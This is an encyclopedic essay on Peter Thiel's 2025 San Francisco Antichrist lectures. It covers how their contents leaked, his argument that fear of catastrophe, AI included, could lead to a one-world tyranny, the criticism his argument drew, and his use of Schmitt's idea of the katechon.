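# Peter Thiel's 2025 Antichrist lectures and their case against AI safety advocates

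## The four lectures and how their contents became known

In September and October 2025 the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. He argued that in this century such a figure would come to power by promising to protect people from catastrophe, and then rule the world through a single government. He counted well-known campaigners on the dangers of artificial intelligence among the "legionnaires" who prepare the way for the Antichrist. He also discussed the katechon, the force that holds back such a figure in one New Testament letter. The lectures were off the record, so outsiders know their contents from one attendee's notes, leaked recordings and transcripts, and the many other occasions on which Thiel has made much the same case.

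Thiel co-founded PayPal, the online payments company, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to American police, military and intelligence agencies. Smith, in *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures*, put Thiel's fortune at about $20.8 billion when the series began. Thiel backed Donald Trump early, in 2016, and helped launch the political career of JD Vance, now vice president. He grew up Lutheran. As a student at Stanford, he encountered the ideas of René Girard, a French thinker who held that people learn what to want by imitating one another and that the resulting rivalries end in violence. Girard strongly influenced Thiel's reading of Christianity.

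### The terms

The Bible uses the word "antichrist" only in the letters of John, and Seen & Unseen's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* dates the line about "the spirit of the Antichrist" to between 95 and 110 AD. Later readers merged this figure with the "man of lawlessness" in 2 Thessalonians and the beast in Revelation to form one tyrant who deceives the world shortly before Christ returns. Thiel uses the word for a person or system that rules a one-world state.

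In Revelation, Armageddon is the place where the kings of the earth gather for the final battle, and the word has come to mean the battle itself. Thiel uses the word for destruction on that scale from any cause, whether war, technology or environmental collapse.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as one, so both of Thiel's dangers are existential risks, a term his opponents routinely use.

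AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its advocates disagree about whether development should slow down or stop, and some work for the companies that build advanced AI.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety.

### The event and its host

The Christian nonprofit ACTS 17 Collective hosted the series. It takes its name from the chapter of Acts in which Paul preaches to the intellectuals of Athens. The letters also stand for "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society", which Christianity Today's *Wouldn't It Be Funny if We Tricked a Bunch of People* (2025) calls a backronym. Two friends from a San Francisco megachurch, Michelle Stephens and Michele Chinn Fahey, run the group. Stephens told Religion News Service, for *Silicon Valley's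 Christ-curious moment*, that she wants to reach people with "significant money, fame, and power". She thinks they badly need Christianity because so many of them see what they are building as the saviour.

The group was close to Thiel from the start. Stephens's husband, Trae, is a partner at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, and Thiel spoke on "political theology" at the group's first event in May 2024.

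The lectures took place at the Commonwealth Club, on the San Francisco waterfront, on four Mondays in 2025 (15, 22 and 29 September and 6 October). According to *The Antichrist*, ACTS 17 Collective's online listing for the series, each evening had an hour's lecture, half an hour of questions from Peter Robinson and half an hour of questions from the audience, with drinks before and after. Robinson hosts an interview programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and had already questioned Thiel on the subject there. The organisers sold tickets only for the full set, because each lecture built on the last. A set cost $200, and phones were not allowed, according to Arc Magazine. The series sold out, and on the first night protesters in devil costumes crowded the pavement outside.

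The listing stated that the lectures were off the record. Thiel seems to have understood that this rule would increase public interest. *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) quotes him telling the audience that keeping people out of the room is "a pretty good marketing shtick".

### The notes and the leak

The rule held for three days, until 18 September, when an attendee named Kulkarni, a technology worker, published his notes on the first lecture. Stephens replied on X that he had broken a policy the organisers had "reiterated many times", and revoked his ticket without a refund. Giatti (2025), in *ACTS 17 Collective pulls attendee's ticket for Peter Thiel's 'Antichrist' lecture series*, gives Kulkarni's first name as Kiran, while Gazetteer SF's *The holy hypocrisy of Peter Thiel's Armageddon* gives it as Kshitij. The notes soon came down, but an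 archived copy survived. Giatti cautioned that nobody had established whether the notes were accurate.

A much larger leak followed in October, when The Washington Post obtained audio of the whole series, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. The Post quoted Thiel in the opening lecture describing the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He said it would be someone like Greta Thunberg, the climate activist, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years about the dangers of AI. Arc Magazine reported that The Guardian received tapes from an anonymous source and quoted Thiel's remark that "one world or not" is in a sense the same question as "antichrist or Armageddon".

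Reuters had both transcripts and audio, and its reporter Jeffrey Dastin focused his story on money. Thiel told the audience that he had urged Elon Musk to leave the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise most of their wealth to charity. He said he had used actuarial tables to calculate that Musk's chance of dying within the year was equivalent to giving $1.4 billion to Bill Gates, the pledge's co-founder. Thiel said Musk took the point seriously.

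The two fullest accounts come from politically opposed sources: the libertarian magazine Reason and Gil Duran, a journalist and harsh critic of Thiel. Reason acquired recordings, and its article, *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, assigns many of the quotations to particular lectures. Duran had transcripts, which he checked against audio that he agreed not to publish. His article in The Nerd Reich, *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize'*, contains the longest verbatim passages. Religion News Service also obtained transcripts.

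Neither Thiel nor ACTS 17 is known to have released an official transcript, but the leaked material appears to be nearly complete. The four two-hour evenings total eight hours, the length Dastin gives for the series, and Reason's writer listened to more than seven.

The excerpts agree almost word for word where they overlap. Reason and Duran both quote Thiel complaining of "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", and Dastin and Duran both report that he said Gates became a billionaire at 31. This agreement makes it very unlikely that any one outlet invented its material, but it is weaker evidence than several independent witnesses would provide, because the recordings may all come from one person in the room. Kulkarni's notes are only modestly detailed, but they are useful here because he wrote them as a member of the audience and published them before the leak.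 They already pair a one-world state with Armageddon and cite the same verse from the first letter to the Thessalonians that Reason's writer heard on the recordings.

Thiel's own side has also treated the words as genuine. When reporters asked after the leak about a passage on whether Trump might be the Antichrist, a spokesman told the Post that Thiel does not believe this and had been challenging Trump's liberal critics to make the case if they wanted him to listen. In explaining the remark, the spokesman implicitly accepted that Thiel had made it.

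The wording of these quotations is much more reliable than the impression a short one leaves, as the same passage shows. In Dastin's story, Thiel muses, "Do you think Trump is the Antichrist?" and then offers a hearing, which sounds as if he is entertaining the idea. In Duran's longer version, he offers the hearing only to a liberal who would argue the point sincerely and rationally. Religion News Service quotes Thiel's parting compliment to his hosts, ACTS 17, that their work in San Francisco is more important than all other Christian work in the world combined. In Duran's transcript, he introduces this as a "very heretical thought" and qualifies it with "perhaps". Duran's own headline says the Antichrist wants a Nobel Peace Prize, but the sentence he quotes is about "wannabe Antichrists".

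### What each lecture covered

On 15 September Thiel introduced himself as "a small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", and said that his fear of the Antichrist was his only departure from classical liberal orthodoxy. According to Kulkarni's notes, he set out his main thesis by starting with the secular fears of the age (AI, bioweapons, nuclear war) and adding the Antichrist, in the form of a one-world government. He discussed the Renaissance painter Luca Signorelli, Francis Bacon and Adam Smith, according to the same notes, and insisted in answer to a question that the Antichrist must now be an individual, not merely an institution. Thiel is usually less firm on this point, and Reason's writer, drawing on all four lectures, described an "Antichrist-like system".

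The lecture of 22 September turned to the people and political institutions that would help the Antichrist. According to Reason, Thiel called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He also discussed Leviathan, the all-powerful state that Thomas Hobbes described in 1651, which keeps the peace by frightening its subjects. In Thiel's view, the Antichrist could use an existing state of this kind and would not need to build one.

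Money was a main subject on 29 September. Thiel argued that over the past 25 years governments had quietly built the means to monitor and tax wealth anywhere in the world. His examples were the Patriot Act, the erosion of Swiss banking secrecy, and the messaging network banks use for international payments, SWIFT. He linked these developments to the verses in Revelation 13 in which nobody may buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

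Another passage in Duran's transcripts is undated but probably comes from the same evening. In it, Thiel asked how one man could take over the world within a single lifetime. He argued that the Antichrist is likely to be "a youthful conqueror", since Christ and Alexander the Great both died at 33. He suggested that wealth may now be the quickest route to power, which is why he was interested in Gates at 31. At this point he handed $200 to a member of the audience. He said that large private fortunes could also help people resist the Antichrist, if the tax authorities did not take them first.

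The final lecture, on 6 October, was about what to do, but Thiel gave little instruction. He told the audience that there "are choices we have to make" and left those choices to them. He also asked, "Am I a genius or an insane person?" Reason's writer considers Thiel's refusal to offer any "systematic formula" perhaps the most libertarian thing in the series.

These accounts give no dates for some of Thiel's more striking remarks. He called the United States the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. He also worried about a "caesaropapist" world state, in which a single power rules both church and government, so he hoped Vance and the Pope would quarrel more.

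### Earlier and later versions

Very little of this was new in September 2025. Bradley Onishi, a scholar of religion who has followed Thiel's talks, told Gazetteer SF that he found "not much new" in Kulkarni's notes. The outlet lists earlier talks at the Hoover Institution in 2019 and Oxford in 2023, and an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in 2024. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* adds off-the-record lectures at Harvard and the University of Austin. Thiel had also tried out the material on Catholic theologians at the University of Innsbruck. The Austrian magazine Falter revealed that event, and The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* relayed the news in English.

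Two of the public interviews matter most because anyone can compare them with the leaked excerpts. Robinson recorded a long conversation with Thiel on 8 October 2024. The Hoover Institution (2024) released it in two parts, the first on the end times and technology and the second on the Antichrist. In the second part, Thiel says one can think of the Antichrist as "a type, a system, a person", a looser position than the one Kulkarni noted down a year later.

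In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel what the Antichrist meant to him, and Thiel replied, "How much time do we have?" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*). In that interview Thiel said that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon "nonstop". Reason's writer heard nearly the same sentence on the recording of the first lecture. Thiel had also brought up Thunberg with Douthat. Yudkowsky seems to have been a new addition, since Gizmodo's writer knew of no earlier occasion when Thiel had grouped him with her.

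Thiel has continued to give versions of the lectures since San Francisco:

- Paris, January 2026.
- Rome, March 2026, as Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reported.
- Nashville, 28 September and 5, 12 and 19 October 2026, the dates in The Pamphleteer's *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*.

Thiel has also published part of the argument in two co-authored essays for the religious journal First Things. The first, "Voyages to the End of the World", came out after the San Francisco series, and Fortune (2026) describes the second as more pointed.

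## The Antichrist who promises peace and safety

Thiel thinks that people should fear a world tyranny more than a world catastrophe. His argument has five steps. He has never set them out as a list, but he follows much the same order in the San Francisco recordings, in his 2024 interview with Robinson and in his 2025 interview with Douthat:

1. Modern technology has made Armageddon possible.
2. People who fear Armageddon turn to world government as the default remedy.
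3. A leader who talks about Armageddon without pause can therefore claim power over the whole world.
4. A government with that power would be totalitarian and would stop science.
5. The remedy may therefore be worse than the danger.

### From the bomb to world government

Thiel's argument starts in 1945, with nuclear weapons. He told Robinson in the Hoover Institution interview that these weapons can "rain down fire and brimstone", so he finds it strange that people do not compare them with biblical prophecy. He takes the prophecies as a warning about what humans might do if left to themselves and does not think they make the disaster inevitable.

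For Thiel, the bomb also fills a plot hole in two stories about the Antichrist, a 1900 novella by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and *Lord of the World*, a slightly later novel by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world, but neither author explains how. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches, nobody can remember a word of them, and everyone submits. In the second part of the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel argues that readers in 1900 could not yet imagine weapons that might end the world, but that after 1945 the fear of such weapons was strong enough for a would-be ruler to exploit.

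Thiel and Sam Wolfe trace the history of this fear in *Voyages to the End of the World* (*First Things*, November 2025). In 1943 Wendell Willkie, a former Republican presidential candidate, published *One World*, a bestseller that presented world government as desirable and inevitable. Three years later a propaganda film, *One World or None*, presented it as the only way to survive, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer agreed. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy called for an international system that could settle disputes and so let countries abolish their weapons.

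Thiel considers "one world or none" the same choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon", but he thinks the wording matters a great deal. People who hear the secular version choose one world, because nobody wants the alternative. In the religious version both options sound bad, so people start looking for a third.

This history is also the best evidence against him. Fear of nuclear war was intense in 1946 and again in 1962, and no world government followed. Thiel and Wolfe concede that the Cold War "threw a curtain" over the project. Governments kept their sovereignty and signed limited treaties, such as the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Thiel and Wolfe reply that apocalyptic fears have since multiplied and now include AI, climate change and bioweapons as well as nuclear war. Even if so, they need a reason to think that the newer fears will lead to world government when the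 fear of nuclear war did not.

### The slogan

Thiel relies on two verses for his claim about how the Antichrist will talk. In Matthew 24:6 Jesus tells his disciples that they will hear of wars and rumours of wars but must not be troubled, because the end has not yet come. Reason reported that Thiel cited this verse in the first lecture when he said the Antichrist will talk about Armageddon nonstop. The verse does not mention an Antichrist, though in the one before it Jesus warns of deceivers who will claim to be Christ.

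The other verse is 1 Thessalonians 5:3, in which Paul writes that sudden destruction will come upon people while they are saying "peace and safety". Thiel makes these words the Antichrist's slogan. Robinson summed up the combined reading as the Antichrist scaring people and then offering to save them, and Thiel agreed. Thiel added that there is nothing wrong with peace and safety as such, but he worries that a ruler can gain far more power with the slogan when the alternative is the destruction of everything than he could have in 1750.

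Commentators usually read Paul's verse in nearly the opposite way from Thiel. Just before it, Paul writes that the day of the Lord will come like a thief in the night, and soon after he tells his readers to stay awake. The people who say "peace and safety" are the complacent, who think nothing is about to happen. Paul mentions no ruler here, and the man of lawlessness appears only in the second letter. A common cross-reference is Jeremiah 6:14, where false prophets say "peace, peace" when there is no peace. On this reading, someone who warns of disaster is doing what Paul and Jeremiah did, and Paul is rebuking those who assure the public that the danger is exaggerated.

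Thiel himself has used the phrase in something like the usual sense, to describe a time when people are calm and nobody has to frighten them. In a passage transcribed by The Nerd Reich, he says governments built their financial controls "under cover of relative peace and safety", in an uneventful "Groundhog-Day" century.

In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) treats the political idea more kindly than the exegesis. He accepts that "peace" can be a slogan that covers violence or injustice, but objects that Thiel turns this insight into distrust of every international institution. Spadaro's concession does not depend on what Paul meant. Thiel loses scriptural authority for his prediction, but he is still right that frightened people sometimes hand over power.

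Thiel could find stronger scriptural support in Daniel. Joe Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, points to the fourth beast of Daniel 7, a kingdom that will "devour the whole earth". Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and is Jewish, reads Daniel and Revelation as warnings against empires that try to take the place of Christ or of God's covenants. This supports a fear of world empire, but not the further claim that the emperor will win power by promising safety.

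### Why a world state would stop science

Robinson asked Thiel about Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule's view that very large governments can be good if they follow Christian ethics and leave small matters to local bodies. Thiel replied that the matters in question, such as controlling nuclear weapons or the climate, are too large to leave to the city of Palo Alto, so power would collect at the top. Taxes would rise because nobody could leave to avoid them, and the result would be like "East Germany with no escape". To stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI, the state would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere.

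The model for this state is Hobbes's Leviathan, except that it would rule the whole planet and its purpose would be to prevent Armageddon rather than civil war. Its subjects, unlike those of Hobbes's state, could not flee abroad. In the second lecture Thiel said that the Antichrist would ride Leviathan "to take over the world". Hobbes took the name from a biblical sea monster, and Thiel and Wolfe reproduce a medieval picture, from about 1120, of the Antichrist sitting on the monster's back.

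Thiel based his claim that this ruler would stop science on a contrast he drew in the opening lecture. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he said that in the 17th or 18th century the Antichrist would have been "a Dr. Strangelove" (the deranged nuclear strategist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film), a scientist doing "evil crazy science". In the 21st century, he said, the Antichrist is a Luddite.

Thiel and Wolfe explain the change in their 2025 essay. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), sailors reach Bensalem, an island that a scientific institute secretly controls. Thiel and Wolfe translate its name as "son of peace" or "son of safety" and identify one of its inhabitants, the wise Joabin, as the Antichrist. They argue that a tyrant in Bacon's day could promise safety through science, but after the atom bomb would do better to promise protection from it. Their modern example is Alan Moore's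 comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), in which the billionaire Adrian Veidt fakes an alien attack on New York, killing millions and frightening the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government.

But Veidt is not a Luddite, because he needs extraordinary technology to build his alien. A real government would likewise need very advanced computing to monitor every keystroke. A world state would have good reason to take control of science, and much less reason to end it. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow restates the thesis roughly as the claim that the Antichrist either monopolises to stop progress or stops progress to monopolise. This version is more plausible, but it means that the tyrant does not closely resemble a Luddite.

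Several Italian critics objected that Thiel defines the Antichrist far too broadly. Bove reported that *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, complained that his description fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Spadaro made a similar complaint, quoted in The Advocate, that on Thiel's account any attempt to regulate AI prepares the Antichrist's reign. Thiel's wording was milder in 2024, when he told Robinson that the new technologies are dangerous and that people must find some way to talk about them, but that it is "even more dangerous not to do them".

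### Stagnation

That remark depends on Thiel's long-standing claim of stagnation, that progress outside computing has slowed greatly since about 1970. His best-known version is the complaint that people wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, Twitter's old limit on the length of a post.

Without economic growth, one group can gain only if another loses, and politics becomes a fight over fixed shares. Thiel told Robinson that a society that deliberately stopped growing, as he thinks the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* (1972) recommended, would become "a zero sum nasty Malthusian society" and then an autocratic one. In his account, stagnation is therefore a second route to tyranny that needs no Antichrist to plan it, and officials who sincerely wanted only to prevent accidents could start a country down it.

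AI is especially important in this account because Thiel sees little other technological progress. He told Douthat that without AI "there's just nothing going on". Yet in the same interview he put AI at roughly the scale of the internet in the late 1990s and doubted it would be enough to end the stagnation. If AI's effect is that modest, slowing it would do less harm than his warnings suggest.

The history since 1970 also fits Thiel's warning poorly. Slow technological progress is different from zero growth, and the world economy has grown a great deal since then. In the same decades, Spain, Portugal, much of Latin America and much of Eastern Europe became democracies. Thiel's warning may still be right about a society with no growth at all, but the period he calls stagnant has not tested it.

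### A system already half built

The financial systems Thiel listed in his third lecture work in different ways. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks in most countries report foreigners' accounts to the local tax authority, which passes the details to their home countries. The United States does not take part, as Thiel noted, but it taxes its citizens wherever they live, and a Treasury bureau, FinCEN, polices suspicious payments. A bank that loses access to SWIFT can hardly do business abroad, which makes the network useful for enforcing sanctions.

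Together, these systems would let whoever controlled them find almost anyone's money and stop it from moving. Thiel said he had tried to build a way round them at PayPal, but that PayPal "got co-opted", so others had to create Bitcoin and the dollar-pegged digital currency Tether.

He gave Douthat two examples from outside finance. He said the Food and Drug Administration in practice regulates medicines for the whole world, because other countries defer to it. He said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same effect on reactors, so nobody could design a small modular reactor and build it in Argentina, because the Argentines would defer to the American regulators.

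The examples show that rules can reach most of the world without a world government, but they fit the rest of the thesis less well. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in fear after the attacks of September 2001, matches Thiel's account of how power grows. But the Common Reporting Standard came out of a campaign against tax evasion, not fear of Armageddon. Deference to American regulators is voluntary and patchy. The European Union, for example, has its own medicines agency, and Argentina began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014.

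### The third way

Thiel told Robinson that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but "way more" about the Antichrist, because nobody else does. He said newspapers discuss Armageddon freely, while anyone who brings up the Antichrist sounds as if he came from another planet. Neglect is a reason to give a danger more attention, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Many people who never use the word Antichrist also already fear totalitarian government.

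In Thiel and Wolfe's "Voyages", a Christian who is asked "Antichrist or Armageddon?" answers "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". Their model is *One Piece*, Eiichiro Oda's popular manga about pirates who defy a World Government. That government has ruled for eight hundred years under a hidden sovereign, whom Thiel and Wolfe identify with the Antichrist. The government suppresses an older technology while keeping a weapon like a nuclear bomb for itself. Thiel and Wolfe trust Oda to reveal "a narrow, third way" between the pirates' anarchy and the government's tyranny, but he had not finished the story when they wrote, so they could not say what that way was.

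Thiel was more practical in 2024. He wanted countries to keep trading but to send negotiators who do not believe in free trade, because a believer will not bother with the details. He also wanted dangerous technologies to go ahead, but he did not explain who would stop one, such as an engineered virus, if it proved too dangerous.

Farrow rejects the question itself. He writes that Paul and John would not have thought it sensible and that its answer can only be "both", since Armageddon is "Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate". Thiel had told Robinson something very similar, that in the biblical accounts the Antichrist comes first, his world state goes wrong, and Armageddon follows anyway. If events happen in that order, world government would not prevent Armageddon. This strengthens Thiel's case against world government but leaves him with no biblical basis for answering "neither". A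 reader who takes the two names as labels for two kinds of disaster can still try to avoid both, but Thiel claims that theology improves on the secular question, so the objection weakens his argument.

Spadaro challenges the comparison on other grounds. He argues that the world of competing powers Thiel prefers would find it harder to deal with the global risks Thiel himself acknowledges. Refusing the remedy may therefore make the danger worse. Thiel needs to address that possibility before he can conclude that the remedy is the greater evil, and his appeal to new technologies does not address it.

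### Rome and the second essay

Thiel's Rome lectures in March 2026 met opposition before they began. Italian lawmakers called his ideas "scandalous" and asked for more openness about the government's dealings with Palantir. The Catholic University of America, whose new Cluny Institute was involved, told the National Catholic Reporter that it was neither sponsoring nor hosting the event. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Trinity College Dublin, called the visit "an operation hostile to the papacy", according to nss magazine.

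The sharpest attack came from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised two popes on AI. He described Thiel's career as a long "heresy against the liberal consensus" and a challenge to the foundations of civil coexistence. In the title of his essay, he asked whether one must burn Peter Thiel. Yuin Labs' *Termites* traces this wording to a French formula, borrowed from Simone de Beauvoir, that announces a serious reckoning with a dangerous thinker. If Benanti's political charge is right, Thiel's argument is more than a warning about tyranny, because it challenges the shared rules by which people already live together as well as a future world state.

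According to Spadaro, Thiel also changed his emphasis in Rome. He now said the greatest risk was an "unjust peace", a stable order for which people give up their freedom. He considered global war unlikely, gave a just peace a less than even chance, and thought an unjust peace more likely than not. Because an unjust peace could take many forms, this prediction is easier to defend than that of a single world ruler, but it is also much harder to refute.

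Thiel described the reception himself in *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026), again written with Wolfe. He had expected the Church to ignore him but found paparazzi outside the door and a priest publicly wondering whether to burn him at the stake. Thiel and Wolfe then argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and said so openly only after he resigned. Their best evidence is a 2015 letter in which Benedict wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding".

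They suggest that Benedict was thinking of Hans Küng, a liberal theologian and his former colleague at Tübingen. Solovyov's Antichrist holds an honorary degree from Tübingen, a detail Benedict mentioned more than once. This Antichrist also promises universal peace, and Küng proposed a "World Ethos", a moral code for all religions, without which he thought humanity would not survive. Benedict never named Küng as his suspect, so this part of the essay relies on hints. The example still adds to the larger thesis, because Küng offered survival through a shared morality without commanding a state.

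Thiel and Wolfe's essay differs from what readers of Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), would expect. The article describes an Antichrist who "builds harmonized regulatory regimes" and, in the headline's words, "is a tech and climate regulator", but the essay names AI only once, in a list of things that young people fear, and does not discuss regulation. Lichtenberg's description fits the lectures better. In Nashville that autumn, Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of taking up AI to distract from the Church's child abuse scandals, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

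### What would count against the thesis

Thiel has given the Antichrist several identifying marks, but he applies most of them loosely. He expects a young conqueror, but he told his San Francisco audience that he did not want to be "way too literal" about the number 33, and that in an age of old rulers "66 is the new 33". He then said that they could take the Antichrist's three and a half years in power "very, very literally", and wondered whether the United States requires presidents to be at least 35 as a precaution against the Antichrist.

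Another mark of the Antichrist is a rapid rise. Thiel raised Bill Gates as a candidate, apparently as a joke, then dismissed him, keeping as the only resemblance how quickly Gates grew rich. Many founders of technology companies, including Thiel, also grew rich quickly. Jill Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, applied the criteria to Thiel after the Nashville lectures and concluded that his wealth, influence and surveillance technology made him a top candidate.

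Trump ought to be a good test, because he was campaigning for the Nobel Peace Prize when Thiel said that would-be Antichrists want one. Thiel offered to hear the case against Trump, but the spokesman who explained the offer added that, as Thiel knows, Trump's critics "can't and won't" make it, so the offer is hardly a test. An attendee in Nashville a year later thought Thiel was "hedging his bets" about who the Antichrist might be (*Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, VisuNews, 2026).

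Lonsdale has the best answer to this complaint. He compares the Antichrist to a beginner's rough strategy for a complicated game. The strategy is wrong in various ways, but any guess is better than none, and the player improves it by playing. On this view, the old stories can help people see how a promise of safety might go wrong, even if Thiel identifies no one and doesn't believe that the Antichrist is one person. Lonsdale also cites Thiel's early bets on Facebook, SpaceX and Trump, but these are weaker support, because a venture investor can be wrong most of the time and still get rich from a few successes.

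The comparison with a game is a fair defence of using the idea to think with. But a player improves by losing games, and Thiel has not said what would show his idea to be wrong. A worldwide agreement that restricts a dangerous technology for decades and stays limited might do so. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looks like such a case. Thiel could reply that refrigerants are a far narrower matter than AI, but he would then have to say how broad a treaty must be before he counts it as a step towards the Antichrist.

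## The katechon, the force that holds the Antichrist back

Thiel believes that fear of catastrophe pushes people towards world government, so he has to explain why nobody has set one up. His answer is the katechon, Greek for "that which restrains". The idea comes from two verses of the New Testament, and Thiel came to it largely through a German jurist who supported Hitler. Little of what Thiel has said about the katechon is in the San Francisco recordings. He explained it more fully to Tyler Cowen in *Political Theology* (2024), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, and to the Italian journalist Mattia Ferraresi (2025) two months before the lectures.

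### Two verses in Thessalonians

In the second letter to the Thessalonians, Paul calms readers who think the day of the Lord has already come. He tells them the man of lawlessness must first appear, sit in the temple of God and proclaim himself God. Paul says something is holding this man back for now (2:6–7). Once it is out of the way, he will appear, and Jesus will destroy him.

Paul reminds his readers that he already told them about this in person, and he never names the restrainer. Verse 6 uses a neuter form, *to katechon* ("what restrains"), and verse 7 a masculine one, *ho katechon* ("the one who restrains"), so the restrainer seems to be both a thing and a person. The restrainer appears nowhere else in the Bible. Michael Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, thinks Thiel's reading therefore reveals more about Silicon Valley than about Paul.

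The early Christian writer Tertullian identified the katechon as the Roman Empire. This fits the grammar, since the neuter can mean the empire and the masculine its emperor. Many Christians have extended his reading to government in general, because in Romans 13 Paul calls rulers God's servants, who bear the sword against wrongdoers. Martin Luther suggested the institutional Church, according to Ferraresi, and other Protestants prefer the Holy Spirit. Tertullian's reading is difficult to maintain today, because the world did not end when the western half of the empire fell in 476 or when the eastern half fell in 1453.

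Christians also have reason to be unsure whether they want a restrainer, because whatever delays the man of lawlessness also delays the return of Christ, which the first Christians prayed for.

### Schmitt's restrainer and Thiel's teacher

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, turned the katechon into a political idea. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025) explains in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* that Schmitt wanted a world of several large empires and identified a single world order with the Antichrist. Thiel closely follows Schmitt in equating the Antichrist with a one-world state.

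In a notebook entry of December 1947, Schmitt wrote that one must be able to name a katechon for every epoch since Christ. "The place has never been unoccupied", he argued, or else nobody would still be here. The theologian Anthony Bartlett quotes the entry in *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, an essay for Genealogies of Modernity. Schmitt's reasoning is circular, because his only evidence for a restrainer is that the world has not ended, and this fits every candidate for the role equally well.

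His own candidates included the Third Reich. Arc reports that he saw Hitler as the katechon against the Soviet Union and Roosevelt's America. Someone who believes that a single power is holding back the Antichrist can excuse almost anything that power does. Palaver gives the example of a council chaired by Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, which in March 2024 called the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and Russia a katechon.

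Palaver began working on Schmitt at Stanford in 1991, and Farrow writes that Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Palaver wrote as a severe critic of Schmitt, whereas Thiel, in Arc's account, embraced him. The two men still argue about Schmitt. Thiel arranged a meeting with theologians in Innsbruck through Palaver. It took place on 19 and 20 August 2025, according to the library record for *Discussing the Antichrist and Katechon in Innsbruck with Peter Thiel* (2025). Thiel brought four lectures, which he expected to take four hours each, for about twenty guests (The Nerd Reich, citing Falter).

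Thiel values Schmitt's view that politics rests on the division between friends and enemies, but "embraced" is a little strong, since he told Cowen that Schmitt had shown "very bad judgment" over the Nazis. He likes to ask what the millionaire, the general and the priest in Ronald Reagan's coalition could have talked about over dinner, and answers that they were all against communism.

### Anti-communism as the katechon

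Anti-communism is also Thiel's main example of a katechon. He dates it from 1949 to 1989 and told Cowen it was "pretty violent, pretty hard to morally justify, not really that Christian". In San Francisco he seemed to miss it. On Reason's recordings, he said that "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse", and praised the CIA of those decades as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department.

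Tertullian's restrainer, the Roman Empire, held back chaos, while Thiel's, anti-communism, held back a government that would impose too much order. Bartlett finds it strange that Thiel presents the man of *lawlessness* as an excess of law. Thiel could fairly reply that a ruler with nobody above him is lawless in the sense that matters. But if the danger is too much government, it is odd to rely on a strong government for protection.

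Thiel told Ferraresi that when the Berlin Wall fell, the victorious anti-communists had to choose whether to "pack up and go home". Instead they followed George H. W. Bush into his "New World Order", which Thiel calls "anti-Communism in a world with no more Communists". They now wanted to run the world, though their coalition had existed to stop others from doing so.

This story leaves out a good deal. Communism never came close to uniting the world, partly because the communist powers were rivals. Soviet and Chinese troops were shooting at each other on their border in 1969, and Reagan's coalition had nothing to do with that rivalry. Bush's new order didn't become a world state either.

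### Why rivals come to look alike

Thiel explains the change after 1989 with Girard's theory of rivalry. In this theory, two people who learn from each other to want the same thing become rivals, and each watches the other, copies his methods and retaliates against his attacks. As the fight goes on, they grow more alike, and what they were fighting over matters less. Thiel illustrates this with *Romeo and Juliet*, where the Capulets and Montagues are "alike in dignity". He told Cowen that Shakespeare's families are identical, "and that's why they hate each other so much", whereas Marx thought that people fight because their interests differ.

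As a rival of the Antichrist, a katechon can come to resemble it. A country may need bases, spies and allies on every continent to stop a world empire, and these are most of what it would need to become one. Thiel's ancient example is the emperor Claudius, who restrained Nero although both held the same office. Thiel does not mention that Claudius also adopted Nero, which made Nero his heir.

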